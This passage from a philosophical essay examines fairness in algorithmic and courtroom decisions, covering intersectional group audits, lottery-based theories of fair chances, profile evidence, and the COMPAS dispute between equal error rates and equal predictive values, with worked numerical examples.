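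Loi and colleagues allow for such cases by letting G be a combination of traits if the combination is "distinctively socially salient". Black women plausibly qualify, since people often treat them in ways they don't treat Black men or white women. But Loi and colleagues concede that this is "barely a gesture" towards a method, and it's hard to say which other combinations qualify.

Counting every combination of salient traits would avoid that judgement, but the groups soon become tiny, as in the survey with 2,520 combinations. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with 2,592 groups. If the court's 7,500 innocent defendants were divided among that many groups, each group would have fewer than three on average. In a group of three, the court can wrongly convict none, one, two or all of them, so the recorded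 rate cannot be 10%. Groups this small are nearly individuals, so the theorem's difficulty arises again in practice.

### Auditing many groups

Computer scientists have tried to find a middle way between testing a few broad groups and testing everybody separately. Kearns and colleagues used two programs. The first predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. The second used 18 statistics, mostly about race, to search for groups of communities with unusual false positive rates, and the first then had to correct the gaps the second found. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time. The first program was wrong about 12% of the time when some unfairness was allowed and about 21% when it had to remove all the unfairness the second could find. Fairness to many groups thus made the predictions considerably less accurate, but they were still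 better than always predicting low crime.

Kearns and colleagues measured unfairness by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that chance results in tiny groups would not dominate. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points stays under the limit. The measure can also discourage a developer from collecting data. With a gap of 70 points, a group that makes up 1% of the data scores 0.007 and passes, but if the developer adds more members and raises the group's share to 2%, it scores 0.014 and fails. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) adds that the measure becomes uninformative when there are many protected traits.

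Without the weighting, small groups produce false alarms. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many refusals it takes to show that a procedure disadvantages a group. If the procedure refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the smallest group that could show a disadvantage is 35 people, all refused, because a fair procedure would refuse 35 people in a row only about 2.5% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues call this the resolution limit. It is a more serious problem for fair equality of chances than for a comparison of raw refusal rates, because only the deserving members of each group can show whether the procedure turns away deserving people unequally.

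Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a program is accurate enough for every group, instead of equally accurate for all. An optimist presumes that it is until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist presumes the opposite. Suppose "enough" means being right 70% of the time. By their formula, a program that judges five members of a group of ten correctly passes the optimist's test, because ten people are too few to rule out a true accuracy of 70%. A program that judges eight of the ten correctly still fails the pessimist's test. The better presumption depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and a court that may send people to prison has good reason to be pessimistic. But neither test requires equal accuracy, so given enough data, a program that judged 75% of Black women and 95% of everyone else correctly would pass both.

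Recent methods mostly try to keep programs from fitting chance patterns. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) enforces fairness only for groups and collections of groups that are large enough to measure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If a program rejects able Roma women 15 percentage points more often than other able applicants, and the margin of error is 11 points either way, this measure counts 4 points. If the margin is 18 points, it counts none of the gap. The paper reports that training a program this way gives a better balance of fairness and accuracy than older methods when groups are small.

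These are sensible ways to avoid sacrificing accuracy for no benefit. But the Roma women might really be 15 points worse off even if the measure doesn't count the difference. The size of a group is only a reason to doubt the existing data about it, so the moral case for counting the group can be a reason to collect more.

Computation can be an obstacle even with more data. A computer can check 2,592 groups in moments, but the search becomes much harder when groups can depend on many numerical traits at once. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, considered groups that are each defined by a set of weights and include everyone whose weighted sum of traits is above zero. They proved that no efficient method can be relied on to find the worst-treated group, or even one with a modest fraction of its disadvantage.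 The proof assumes that a problem underlying some modern encryption is as hard as cryptographers believe. The result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with Kearns and colleagues' success on real data, but it means that a search that finds no mistreated group does not prove that none exists.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) examines how much data is needed to make a program's probability estimates reliable within every group on a list. For a fixed list, halving the permitted error requires data on about four times as many people. If the list may grow as the permitted error shrinks, it can require data on about eight times as many.

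### Persons, unnoticed groups and different societies

Hinsch holds that only persons are basic sources of moral claims. A football team or a political party can also have claims, but only ones we can explain by the claims of natural persons. Innocent Black women are not even an organisation, so it may seem odd that a court could wrong them as a group.

Fair equality of chances doesn't require groups to have claims of their own. The complaint can be read as belonging to each innocent Black woman who faces a court that makes more mistakes about people like her, with the group's conviction rate as evidence for it. Anyone who reads it this way has to explain why she may compare herself with Black men but not with people born on even days. They can explain this in terms of her own life by arguing that disadvantages add up, and Hinsch accepts something close to this argument. He thinks that a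 single employer who rejects women treats them unfairly, but that this is discrimination in the full sense only if women are rejected in many places.

His point about scoring programs that harm groups nobody has noticed is more damaging. A program might give bad scores to people with three credit cards who have moved house twice and shop late at night. This group is not salient by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. Yet if most banks and employers buy the same program, its mistakes will affect them nearly everywhere they apply for a loan or a job.

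Loi and colleagues could reply that their principle is only a necessary condition, so the program may be unfair to these people for some other reason. That reply is consistent but leaves them without a test. More boldly, they could count any group whose disadvantages accumulate across many settings, whether or not anyone perceives it. This would protect people with unusual combinations of features and still exclude those who are merely unlucky in a single trial. But the theorem would apply again wherever one deterministic program makes most of the decisions, because the deserving people it misjudges would then be a group whose members lose out everywhere.

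Salience also varies between societies, and Loi and colleagues' definition refers to what is salient in the society that the procedure affects. Himmelreich and colleagues mention discrimination against Roma people in Hungarian housing, against French people of Maghrebi descent in the labour market and against people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. A company that sells the same hiring program in all three places would have to test it for unfairness to different groups in each, and might find it fair in one and unfair in another.

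The harm in a higher risk of rejection depends on what else people in the group have to put up with, and that differs from place to place. Cases within a single society are harder, because salience is a matter of degree. In England, a regional accent can affect how people treat a speaker at school, in a job interview and perhaps in the witness box. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition doesn't specify how many settings are enough, so whether innocent people with strong accents can complain of a higher conviction rate depends on the threshold we choose.

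## Group averages and one person's risk of error

Suppose a court convicts one in five innocent women and one in five innocent men. A particular innocent woman may still have run a very different risk from a particular innocent man, because 20% is an average for each group. Anyone who thinks that unequal error rates wrong each person in the worse-treated group, and not just the group, has to explain how a group's rate bears on one defendant's risk.

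### Broome on claims and lotteries

One explanation borrows from the philosopher John Broome. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when fairness requires choosing between people by chance, and found the utilitarian approach inadequate. In his own theory, a person has a claim to a good when somebody owes it to that person in particular, for example because of a need, a right or a debt of gratitude. He holds that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength", so equal claims call for equal treatment.

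Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that this principle is purely comparative. Suppose a doctor can treat either one patient or two others, and all three have equal claims. Either choice treats equal claims unequally, so the only perfectly fair course is to treat nobody. But she should still treat somebody. Broome separately holds that we ought to satisfy people's claims, and here the benefit of treatment outweighs the unfairness.

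If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery treats them equally in one respect, since each has the same chance, but unequally in another, since only one gets the kidney. The lottery is therefore a compromise, less fair than throwing the kidney away but fairer than simply giving it to one of them. On Piller's reading, Broome needs only the idea that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally. Many readers attribute to him the stronger idea that a chance of a kidney is a substitute for a kidney, but having had a chance would do little to console the loser.

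When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery. Brad Hooker objects that if one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, it can't be right to take even a one-in-a-thousand risk that the second person gets it. Piller shares the worry, but denies that Broome's theory recommends a lottery when claims are so unequal, because it would itself be seriously unfair if the person with the much weaker claim won.

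All innocent defendants have an equal claim to an acquittal. Unlike a hospital that is short of treatments, a court has enough acquittals for all of them, but it convicts some because it doesn't know who is innocent. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, traces the fairness of lotteries to the equal chances they give people with equal claims, and thinks this can be a reason to prefer a deliberately constructed lottery to a "natural" one. Nobody sets up a court's mistakes as a lottery, so they are at best a natural one, and we can't assume that they give the innocent equal chances.

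### Holm's argument, and ten innocent defendants

In 2022, Sune Holm applied Broome's theory to mistakes. He argued that several statistical tests of fairness, including equal error rates, all express Broome's principle and differ only in which people they count as having equal claims. One of his examples is a program that helps family doctors decide which patients should see a specialist about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Everyone who has the disease has an equal claim to a referral. Holm took equal false negative rates to mean that all these patients have the same chance of being referred.

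Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. If scarcity or ignorance prevents someone from satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, it is fair to give people with equal claims equal chances.
2. Equal error rates, measured among people with equal claims, give those people equal chances.
3. So equal error rates, measured among people with equal claims, are fair.

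They reject the second step because an error rate is only the number of mistakes divided by the number of people. A hypothetical case of three courts, each trying the same ten innocent defendants, shows what that rate leaves out.

| | Risks of the five women | Risks of the five men | Average risk for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Witness court** | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 20% |
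| **Lottery court** | 20% each | 20% each | 20% |
| **Mixed court** | 20% each | 60%, 40%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 20% |

The witness court convicts anyone a witness has named, and witnesses have mistakenly named one woman and one man. The lottery court ignores the evidence and gives each defendant a one-in-five chance of conviction. The mixed court does the same for the women, but among the men it draws lots only for the two with weak alibis.

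If p₁ to pₙ are the risks of the n innocent people in a group, the group's expected error rate is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Error rates are equal when this average is the same for women and men, however much individual risks vary around it. All three courts therefore have equal error rates, although only the lottery court gives the ten defendants equal chances.

Equal individual risks don't guarantee equal group rates either. The lottery court convicts the same number of women as men only about 32% of the time, because chance will usually favour one sex. The witness court, which gives two people no chance at all, is the only one of the three certain to produce equal rates.

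One can accept this objection without believing that the whole universe is deterministic. Castro and Loi describe a website that guesses from a visitor's data whether to show advertisements in English or Spanish. Once the program has the data, its guess is settled, so a given visitor's chance of a wrong guess is effectively zero or one. The same is true of many programs that score borrowers or defendants. Adding some randomness would not be enough, since equal error rates for each sex and each race can still leave Black women with a higher risk of error.

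The objection defeats Holm's argument as it stands. It also challenges the view that a higher error rate for women gives every innocent woman a complaint. Suppose witnesses had mistakenly named two of the five women and one of the five men. The other three women were always going to be acquitted, so they ran no greater risk than the four men who were not named. If these women have a complaint, it must involve some other notion of chance.

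Castro and Loi end with a suggestion about "statistical individuals", who resemble the average American in official statistics. A statistical innocent woman has no features except her sex and her innocence, so her risk is the group's rate. The "statistical prospects" in Loi and colleagues' account of fair equality of chances are also group averages. That account assumes nothing about anyone's individual risk, so it avoids the objection. But the woman the witness court was certain to convict may wonder why she should care that a statistical woman had an 80% chance of going free. Castro and Loi admit that their suggestion needs much more work before it could provide an answer to her question.

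### Castro's version without chances

Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, later tried to keep Broome's theory but drop the link between group rates and individual chances. Suppose a hospital in a fully deterministic world draws lots for a kidney, and the winner has friends on the staff. Every patient's chance of winning was zero or one, as it would have been if the staff had rigged the draw for their friend. But in an honest draw, the losers would still have lost if they had been the ones with friends on the staff. So Castro asks whether a person's outcome would have been different if a trait that isn't part of their claim had been different.

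Castro illustrates this with an invented law school that predicts applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and their score on the law school admission test. It accepts anyone with a predicted average above 3.7. The school predicts 3.8 for a white man with a college average of 3.5 and a test score of 150, and accepts him. According to the example's causal model, if this applicant had been an equally capable and conscientious Black woman, her college average would have been 3.0 and her test score 145. The school would then have predicted 3.5 and rejected her. If only ability and conscientiousness give an applicant a claim to a place, the school treats equal claims differently.

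Castro also wants stronger claims to get better treatment, again without relying on chances between zero and one, and so proposes measuring risk by how easily things could have gone otherwise. Suppose a school can judge applicants either by their two best scores out of three tests or by their parents' education, and the two methods are equally accurate. A capable student who did badly on the tests could easily have done better on another day, but she couldn't easily have had different parents. Castro counts this in favour of the tests, even though they are no more accurate overall.

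This escapes the zero-or-one objection because it concerns what would have happened in other circumstances, not how probable the actual outcome was. But the test used for the kidney lottery is too strict on its own. A patient who lost an honest draw would have won with a different ticket, and her ticket number has no more to do with her need than her friendships do. Castro writes that a decision depends on the wrong sort of attribute if that attribute is not "grounds for a claim". That standard makes every lottery unfair, which brings back the difficulty that Cangiotti and Loi's theorem raised about all morally arbitrary traits.

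The idea of nearby possibilities helps here, because the patient could easily have drawn another ticket. It also gives a reason to object to a court that convicts people for being born on odd days, since a defendant's birthday is as fixed as her parentage. But Castro leaves the details of measuring nearness for later work, and many cases are unclear. For example, a witness who named the wrong woman might have named someone else in better light, or might have made the same mistake on any evening that month.

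Castro treats equal error rates as evidence about whether a procedure responds to the wrong traits, rather than as what fairness consists in. He calls drawing conclusions from that evidence "an inexact science". This role for equal error rates is sensible, but much more modest than the one Holm had in mind.

### The risk that lawmakers can foresee

Di Bello and O'Neil keep the idea that individuals have a right to equal risks, but measure those risks from the standpoint of the people who design trials. They start with a right that doesn't depend on the risks other people face. An innocent defendant can object to a risk of mistaken conviction if the state could reduce it without taking on an unreasonable burden, given how important it is to avoid such convictions.

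Di Bello and O'Neil argue that a right to adequate protection against mistaken conviction is not enough. Guilty people without a college education reoffend more often than guilty graduates, so acquitting them by mistake leads to more crime. Weighing harms against benefits might then justify trying graduates before twelve jurors and everyone else before six. If this made mistaken convictions more likely for people without degrees, the innocent among them could fairly complain, even if six jurors gave them adequate protection. Di Bello and O'Neil conclude that innocent defendants also have a right to "equal protection", meaning that none should run a higher risk of mistaken conviction than others on comparably serious charges. They are less sure that guilty defendants have a similar right against each other, whereas group fairness covers both innocent and guilty defendants.

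The relevant risk is the one reasonable lawmakers would estimate before any particular crime, when they know the types of defendant but not who will be near which crime. Each of the five women in the witness court may therefore have run a 20% risk, even though the facts settled her verdict, because nobody writing the rules could have known whom the witnesses would name.

This supplies the connection that Holm's argument lacked. Lawmakers can reasonably use the conviction rate among innocent women to estimate any one innocent woman's risk of conviction, as long as they cannot tell in advance which of these women are more likely to be convicted.

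In one of Di Bello and O'Neil's examples of profile evidence, 20% of unemployed, drug-addicted men from broken homes commit serious acts of violence, compared with 0.1% of the general population. If courts admit this statistic, jurors who weigh it correctly will more readily convict defendants who fit the profile, including innocent ones. Lawmakers can predict this effect before the next violent crime.

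The argument does not depend on prejudiced jurors or a socially salient group. Di Bello and O'Neil apply it to people with a gene variant that doubles the likelihood of violent and antisocial behaviour. Fair equality of chances would not count this group unless the variant were more common in some salient group.

It even covers profiles that help the defence. If a defendant with a degree can point out that graduates rarely commit burglary, innocent defendants without degrees face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than she does, although their own risk hasn't increased. Di Bello and O'Neil accept that this is unfair to them. But they think courts should arguably allow such evidence anyway, because excluding it would expose more innocent graduates to conviction without protecting anyone.

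In their view, this objection doesn't apply to witnesses, physical traces and motives, because these can incriminate anybody. That is least obvious for motives, since motive evidence relies on the generalisation that people who quarrel with someone are more likely to kill that person. But almost anyone could have quarrelled with somebody who is later murdered, and lawmakers can't tell in advance who will be in that position.

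However, mistaken identifications follow patterns that lawmakers know about. Di Bello and O'Neil cite a review of experiments that found that a white witness is 56% more likely than a Black witness to misidentify an innocent Black suspect. They rely on jurors to correct for this by giving such identifications less weight, so they want courts to give jurors statistics about witnesses' reliability. New Jersey's Supreme Court already requires judges to instruct jurors about sources of error in eyewitness evidence.

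Giving less weight to weaker evidence is right but does not generally make the risks equal. Suppose witnesses identify 80% of guilty defendants of either race, but also 10% of innocent white defendants and 20% of innocent Black ones. A white defendant is then eight times as likely to be identified if he is guilty as if he is innocent, while a Black defendant is only four times as likely. If the other evidence makes guilt three times as likely as innocence, an identification raises the probability of guilt to 96% for white defendants and 92% for Black defendants.

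| Probability of guilt that jurors require | Innocent white defendants convicted | Innocent Black defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 0% |

The jurors weigh the evidence perfectly in both cases, yet the risks are still unequal. So the difference between profiles and witnesses is less sharp than Di Bello and O'Neil claim. They may still be right that a witness can incriminate anybody, but equal protection concerns how large each person's risk is, not just whether there is one.

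Di Bello and O'Neil's notion of risk also fits trials better than it fits computer programs. Lawmakers cannot foresee the evidence in a future burglary case, but a bank can know what its formula will do with any set of answers on a form. If the formula rejects everyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years, the bank knows beforehand that it will reject all the recent movers who would have repaid. Those applicants' risk of error is 100%, even from the standpoint of the people who designed the procedure. Di Bello and O'Neil limit their argument to deciding guilt in criminal trials, and extending it to lending would rule out nearly every formula that makes mistakes.

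### Whether a profile is evidence of this crime

Di Bello and O'Neil assume that profiles can be good evidence of guilt, but Di Bello and colleagues rejected that assumption in 2026. They distinguish the generic claim that a man commits a burglary at some time from the specific claim that he committed the burglary he is on trial for. The prosecution has to prove the specific claim, and evidence supports it only by making it more probable. They argue that a profile makes the generic claim more probable but has little or no effect on the probability of the specific one.

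They make the case with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The odds of guilt after learning that a suspect has an earlier conviction for burglary are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(earlier conviction | guilty of this burglary) / P(earlier conviction | not guilty of it).

The denominator of this fraction is easy to estimate. Most people who didn't commit this burglary have never committed one, so the denominator is close to the share of the whole population with such a conviction, which Di Bello and colleagues take to be 1%. The numerator depends on how typical this burglary is, which they illustrate with four equally common kinds of burglary.

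| Kind of burglary | Burglars with earlier convictions | Odds of guilt multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Poor area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Poor area, night | 95% | 95 |
| **All burglaries** | 74% | 74 |

If we don't know which kind of burglary this was, they write, the multiplier is "effectively undefined".

But by their own figures, an earlier conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 40 even in a wealthy area in daytime. If the other evidence made guilt and innocence equally likely, the conviction would raise the probability of guilt to 98%, or to 99% using the figure for all burglaries. The conviction would be worthless as evidence only if people with such records, who make up 1% of the population, committed no more than 1% of burglaries of that kind.

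Not knowing the kind of burglary doesn't make the multiplier undefined either, because someone who reasons with probabilities can average over the possible kinds. Di Bello and colleagues reject averaging, as they would for testimony from a witness when nobody knows how far away she stood or how good the light was. Such caution may be wise in jurors, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated aim of staying within a probabilistic account of evidence. They also say elsewhere that the multiplier for a specific crime is close to one, which it couldn't be if it were undefined.

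Another of their examples has a similar problem. Suppose some evidence makes it 50% likely that a man committed this burglary, and we then learn for certain that he commits a burglary at some time in his life. The second fact supports the specific charge, though they see no clear way for it to do so, because everyone who committed this burglary has committed a burglary, while most innocent suspects never do. If one in a hundred innocent suspects commits a burglary at some time, the probability that he is guilty of this one rises from 50% to 99%. An earlier conviction is weaker evidence, because the earlier burglary alone makes it true that he commits a burglary at some time. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people with convictions commit burglaries like this one, and the table suggests that they do so often.

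The paper's distinction is still useful as a warning that general statistics can mislead about an unusual crime. It may also help explain why people object less to profiles in bail decisions, where the question is whether a defendant will commit any offence.

The probabilities in this argument are the degrees of belief that jurors should have in a defendant's guilt, not anyone's risk of conviction, so the argument can't show by itself that innocent people who fit a profile are treated unfairly. It even weakens the case that they are. Di Bello and O'Neil reason that jurors who weigh a profile correctly will convict more of the people who fit it. But if profiles were worthless as evidence, such jurors would ignore them, and admitting them wouldn't raise anyone's risk. Profiles would then do harm only if jurors overrated them, and Di Bello and O'Neil wanted an objection that holds even when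 jurors don't make that mistake. An opponent of profile evidence therefore has to choose between the two arguments. The equal protection argument is stronger because it allows that an earlier conviction can be good evidence and still be unfair to use.

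## Equally reliable verdicts as a rival test

The court that tried 10,000 people convicted 10% of the innocent defendants of each sex, but 78.9% of the men it convicted were guilty, compared with 51.7% of the women. People who think a verdict should be equally reliable for every group will call this court unfair.

Their condition is equal predictive values. For procedures that give scores instead of verdicts, the condition is *calibration* across groups, which requires, for example, that black and white defendants with a risk score of 8 be equally likely to reoffend.

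### Why the two tests conflict

Let p be the base rate, here the share of a group's defendants who are guilty. TPR is the share of the guilty whom the court convicts, FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV is the predictive value of a conviction. In a group of N defendants:

1. There are pN guilty people, and the court convicts TPR × pN of them.
2. There are (1 − p)N innocent people, and the court convicts FPR × (1 − p)N of them.
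3. For every guilty person among the convicted, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV innocent ones.
4. So FPR × (1 − p), divided by TPR × p, equals (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Rearranging the last line gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Chouldechova used this identity in 2016 to explain the COMPAS figures. The identity follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any court that convicts at least some guilty people. For the 6,000 men, it gives 1/2 × 4/15 × 0.75 = 10%, the figure we started with.

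Suppose the court must make its convictions of women as reliable as its convictions of men, while still convicting 75% of the guilty women. Only one woman in eight is guilty, so p/(1 − p) is 1/7 and the false positive rate must be 1/7 × 4/15 × 0.75, or 2.9%. The court can then convict only 100 of the 3,500 innocent women, but it still convicts 400 of the 4,000 innocent men. An innocent man is therefore three and a half times as likely to be convicted as an innocent woman.

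The court can't avoid this by convicting more guilty women. Even if it convicted all 500 guilty women and 10% of the innocent ones, only 58.8% of the convicted women would be guilty. It could instead lower the predictive value of men's convictions to 51.7%, but it would have to convict 35% of the innocent men, which means 1,000 more wrongful convictions.

With the predictive value fixed at 78.9% and the share of guilty people convicted at 75%, an innocent person's risk depends entirely on how many others in the group are guilty:

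| Share of the group's defendants who are guilty | Innocent members convicted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8 (the women) | 2.9% |
| 1 in 3 (the men) | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 2 in 3 | 40% |
| 3 in 4 | 60% |

As Loi and colleagues state the result, a procedure can pass both tests only if the groups have equal base rates or every verdict is correct. (Strictly, a court that got every verdict wrong would also pass, so passing both tests doesn't prove that a court is good.) A court that never convicts an innocent person comes close to passing both. If it convicted 75% of guilty men and 75% of guilty women, its error rates would be the same for both groups and all its convictions would be correct. But 96.6% of the women it acquitted would be innocent, compared with 88.9% of the men.

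The conflict is mild when base rates are close. If 30% of one group and 33% of another were guilty, and everything else were as in the table, equally reliable convictions would mean false positive rates of 8.6% and 9.9%. Few people would object to that difference.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became a public controversy in May 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS's error rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

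Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* said that the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company did not dispute the error rates, but argued that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races, and that fairness required this. ProPublica replied that such figures might satisfy the program's customers, who were mainly judges, but that things looked very different to the defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

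Both sides had their figures roughly right, and the identity shows how they fit together. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Black defendants' higher base rate multiplies the ratio by 1.63. The program also flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, which multiplies it by 1.38. Higher-risk scores were slightly more reliable for black defendants, which reduces the ratio by multiplying it by 0.85.

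Eidelson (2021) explains why such gaps are so common in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. If a group suffers more bad outcomes, more of its members will also have the characteristics that go with those outcomes, including members who never suffer them. For example, a man who will stay out of trouble may still be young, unemployed and previously arrested.

Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that to remove the gap, judges would have to apply a lower cut-off to white defendants. At some scores, they would then detain a white defendant and release a black one who was just as likely to be rearrested. Accurate prediction has a strong tendency to produce the gap, but it doesn't always do so, though Long and Eidelson both write as if it must. Suppose a program flags everyone with a risk above 50%. If all the members of one group have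 a risk of 45%, it flags none of them. If a tenth of another group have a risk of 60% and the rest have a risk of 5%, it flags that tenth, including some who will never reoffend. The second group then has the higher false positive rate despite a much lower base rate.

Northpointe's program also falls short of the company's own standard when we compare men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women. A judge who took a high score at face value would therefore have overestimated how dangerous the women were. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

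*Machine Bias* also relied on faulty data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in assembling the records inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it did change the predictive values, as we would expect from the identity, because predictive values depend on the base rate. If the error rates for all defendants together stay exactly as ProPublica reported them, correcting the base rate lowers the predictive value of a higher-risk score from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore leaves the complaint about error rates largely intact, but it shows that the scores were less reliable than either side had thought.

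### Hinsch's argument for predictive values

Many computer scientists concluded from the dispute that fairness makes several demands which no procedure can meet together. Hinsch thinks this is wrong, and worries that it invites "fairness shopping", in which developers certify their products under whichever test suits their business. He had himself defended error rates as the measure of fairness in 2023, but now thinks that was a mistake. His new argument, applied to the court, runs roughly as follows:

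1. A procedure is unfair if it exposes people to an unreasonable risk of a disadvantage they should not have, and discriminates if that risk is higher for one group than for another.
2. The false positive rate is the risk for people already known to be innocent. If the court knew who they were, it would not need to try them.
3. For a man whose guilt is unknown, we could multiply the false positive rate by the share of men who are innocent. His risk of wrongful conviction is then two thirds of 10%, or 6.7%.
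4. But a sound estimate has to use all the available evidence, a principle Hinsch takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Once the court has convicted the man, the evidence includes his conviction. The chance that he is a victim of error is then the share of convicted men who are innocent, which is 21.1%.
5. This share is 100% minus the predictive value. Equal risks therefore require equal predictive values.
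6. Unequal error rates may just reflect unequal base rates. We have to look at predictive values to find out, so equal error rates are not an independent requirement.

By this standard the court discriminates against women, since 48.3% of the women it convicts are innocent. Hinsch still thinks unequal error rates can matter. If a hiring program overlooks able women more often than able men, fewer women will reach senior positions. He treats this as a problem with how power and income are distributed in society, not with the fairness of the procedure. Eidelson similarly thinks the main problem is that accurate selection reproduces existing inequality, an objection that would apply even to an employer who never made a mistake.

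### The innocent defendant's reply

An innocent man can object to the court that convicts 10% of innocent men and 2.9% of innocent women. He is more likely to be convicted than an innocent woman because a larger share of the men on trial than of the women are guilty, and he is not responsible for what those men did.

Step 2 does not refute him, because a court can have equal error rates without knowing who is innocent, just as a factory can make seat belts that protect tall and short passengers equally well without knowing who will crash. Step 4 does not refute him either. Carnap's principle is about what to believe, and it gives the right answer to somebody who wants to know whether a convicted man is guilty. But the innocent man's complaint is about a risk he ran before the verdict. Similarly, we judge whether a lottery was fair by the chances the losers had before the draw, even though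 all the evidence afterwards shows that they lost. Taken strictly, the principle doesn't support using a group's predictive value either, because the available evidence includes everything in the man's own file.

Hinsch considers a similar reply. An airline passenger from the Middle East knows that he isn't carrying a bomb, so he can use the false positive rate to calculate his own risk of being stopped. The security staff don't know this, so they calculate differently. Hinsch says we can't be required to always treat people according to what they know about themselves. That is true, but equal error rates don't require this. The staff may doubt every passenger's word, as long as the screening stops harmless passengers from different groups equally often.

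Hinsch's own test also works badly in the airport case. Suppose one passenger in a million in each group carries a bomb and the screening always finds it, but it also stops 1% of harmless passengers from one group and 5% from the other. Of the people it stops, about 0.010% carry a bomb in the first group and 0.002% in the second. Hinsch allows small differences between groups, and this one looks tiny unless we compare these predictive values as a ratio, even though the screening stops harmless members of the second group five times as often.

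His last step has a different weakness because it works equally well in reverse. Unequal base rates can produce unequal error rates, but they can also produce unequal predictive values. The court with 10,000 defendants convicts innocent men and women at the same rate, and guilty men and women at the same rate. Its convictions of women are less reliable only because a smaller share of the women are guilty. If base rates can excuse unequal error rates, Hinsch needs a further reason why they can't excuse unequal predictive values.

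Another problem is which verdicts to count. Hinsch concentrates on people wrongly placed at a disadvantage, which in a trial means looking at convictions. But suppose two groups each have 500 guilty and 500 innocent defendants. The court convicts 400 guilty and 100 innocent defendants from the first group, and 200 guilty and 50 innocent from the second. Convictions are 80% reliable in both groups, but innocent defendants have a 20% risk of conviction in the first and 10% in the second. The groups have equal base rates of guilt, so base rates can't explain that difference.

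Hinsch's full condition would rule this out because it also covers acquittals, which are 80% reliable in the first group and 60% in the second. But the full condition is very hard to meet when base rates differ. To give the verdicts on women the same two predictive values as the verdicts on men, the court with 10,000 defendants could convict only about 18 of the 4,000 women, and about 486 of the 500 guilty women would go free. One could instead apply the condition to estimated probabilities of guilt, as calibration does, and these can be equally reliable for groups with different base rates. However, the court still has to turn the probabilities into verdicts, and the predictive values of those verdicts will usually differ between the groups.

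A better argument for predictive values appeals to a common standard of proof. Suppose the court convicts on a single kind of evidence, which turns up against 75% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people of either sex. Given this evidence, a man is 78.9% likely to be guilty and a woman only 51.7% likely, because a smaller proportion of women are guilty. If the standard of proof for everyone is a 75% probability of guilt, the court should convict the man and acquit the woman. It is hard to see why the court should imprison her on a probability of guilt that would be too low to imprison him.

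However, judges could follow this advice only by counting the defendant's sex as evidence, in favour of women and against men. Di Bello and O'Neil object to this kind of profile evidence. If they are right, a court should ignore what it knows about men in general, and its convictions will then be more reliable for some groups than for others. The argument for equally reliable verdicts is more persuasive for decisions where it is legitimate to treat someone differently because of statistics about other people.

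### Hiring without an algorithm

People rarely apply the predictive value test to ordinary decisions. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* describes a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past discrimination has kept most of the women from gaining the experience they need, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, among both men and women.

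| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified and approved | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 162 of 194 (83.5%) | 18 of 66 (27.3%) |

Researchers usually look for bias in hiring with audit studies, sending employers matching applications under men's and women's names. This committee would pass, because changing an applicant's sex would not change its decision. Yet its approvals are three times as reliable for men as for women. It could make them equally reliable by still approving the same 18 qualified women and 32 unqualified men, but only three or four unqualified women. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would see no unfairness here that such a change would correct.

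He argues that three claims cannot all be true: that unequal predictive values are not an unfair bias in hiring, that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect, and that unequal predictive values are an unfair bias in sentencing. He rejects the third. Rejecting the first would imply, strangely, that men could complain of bias even if the committee gave every man extra points for being a man, as long as approved men were still more likely to be qualified than approved women.

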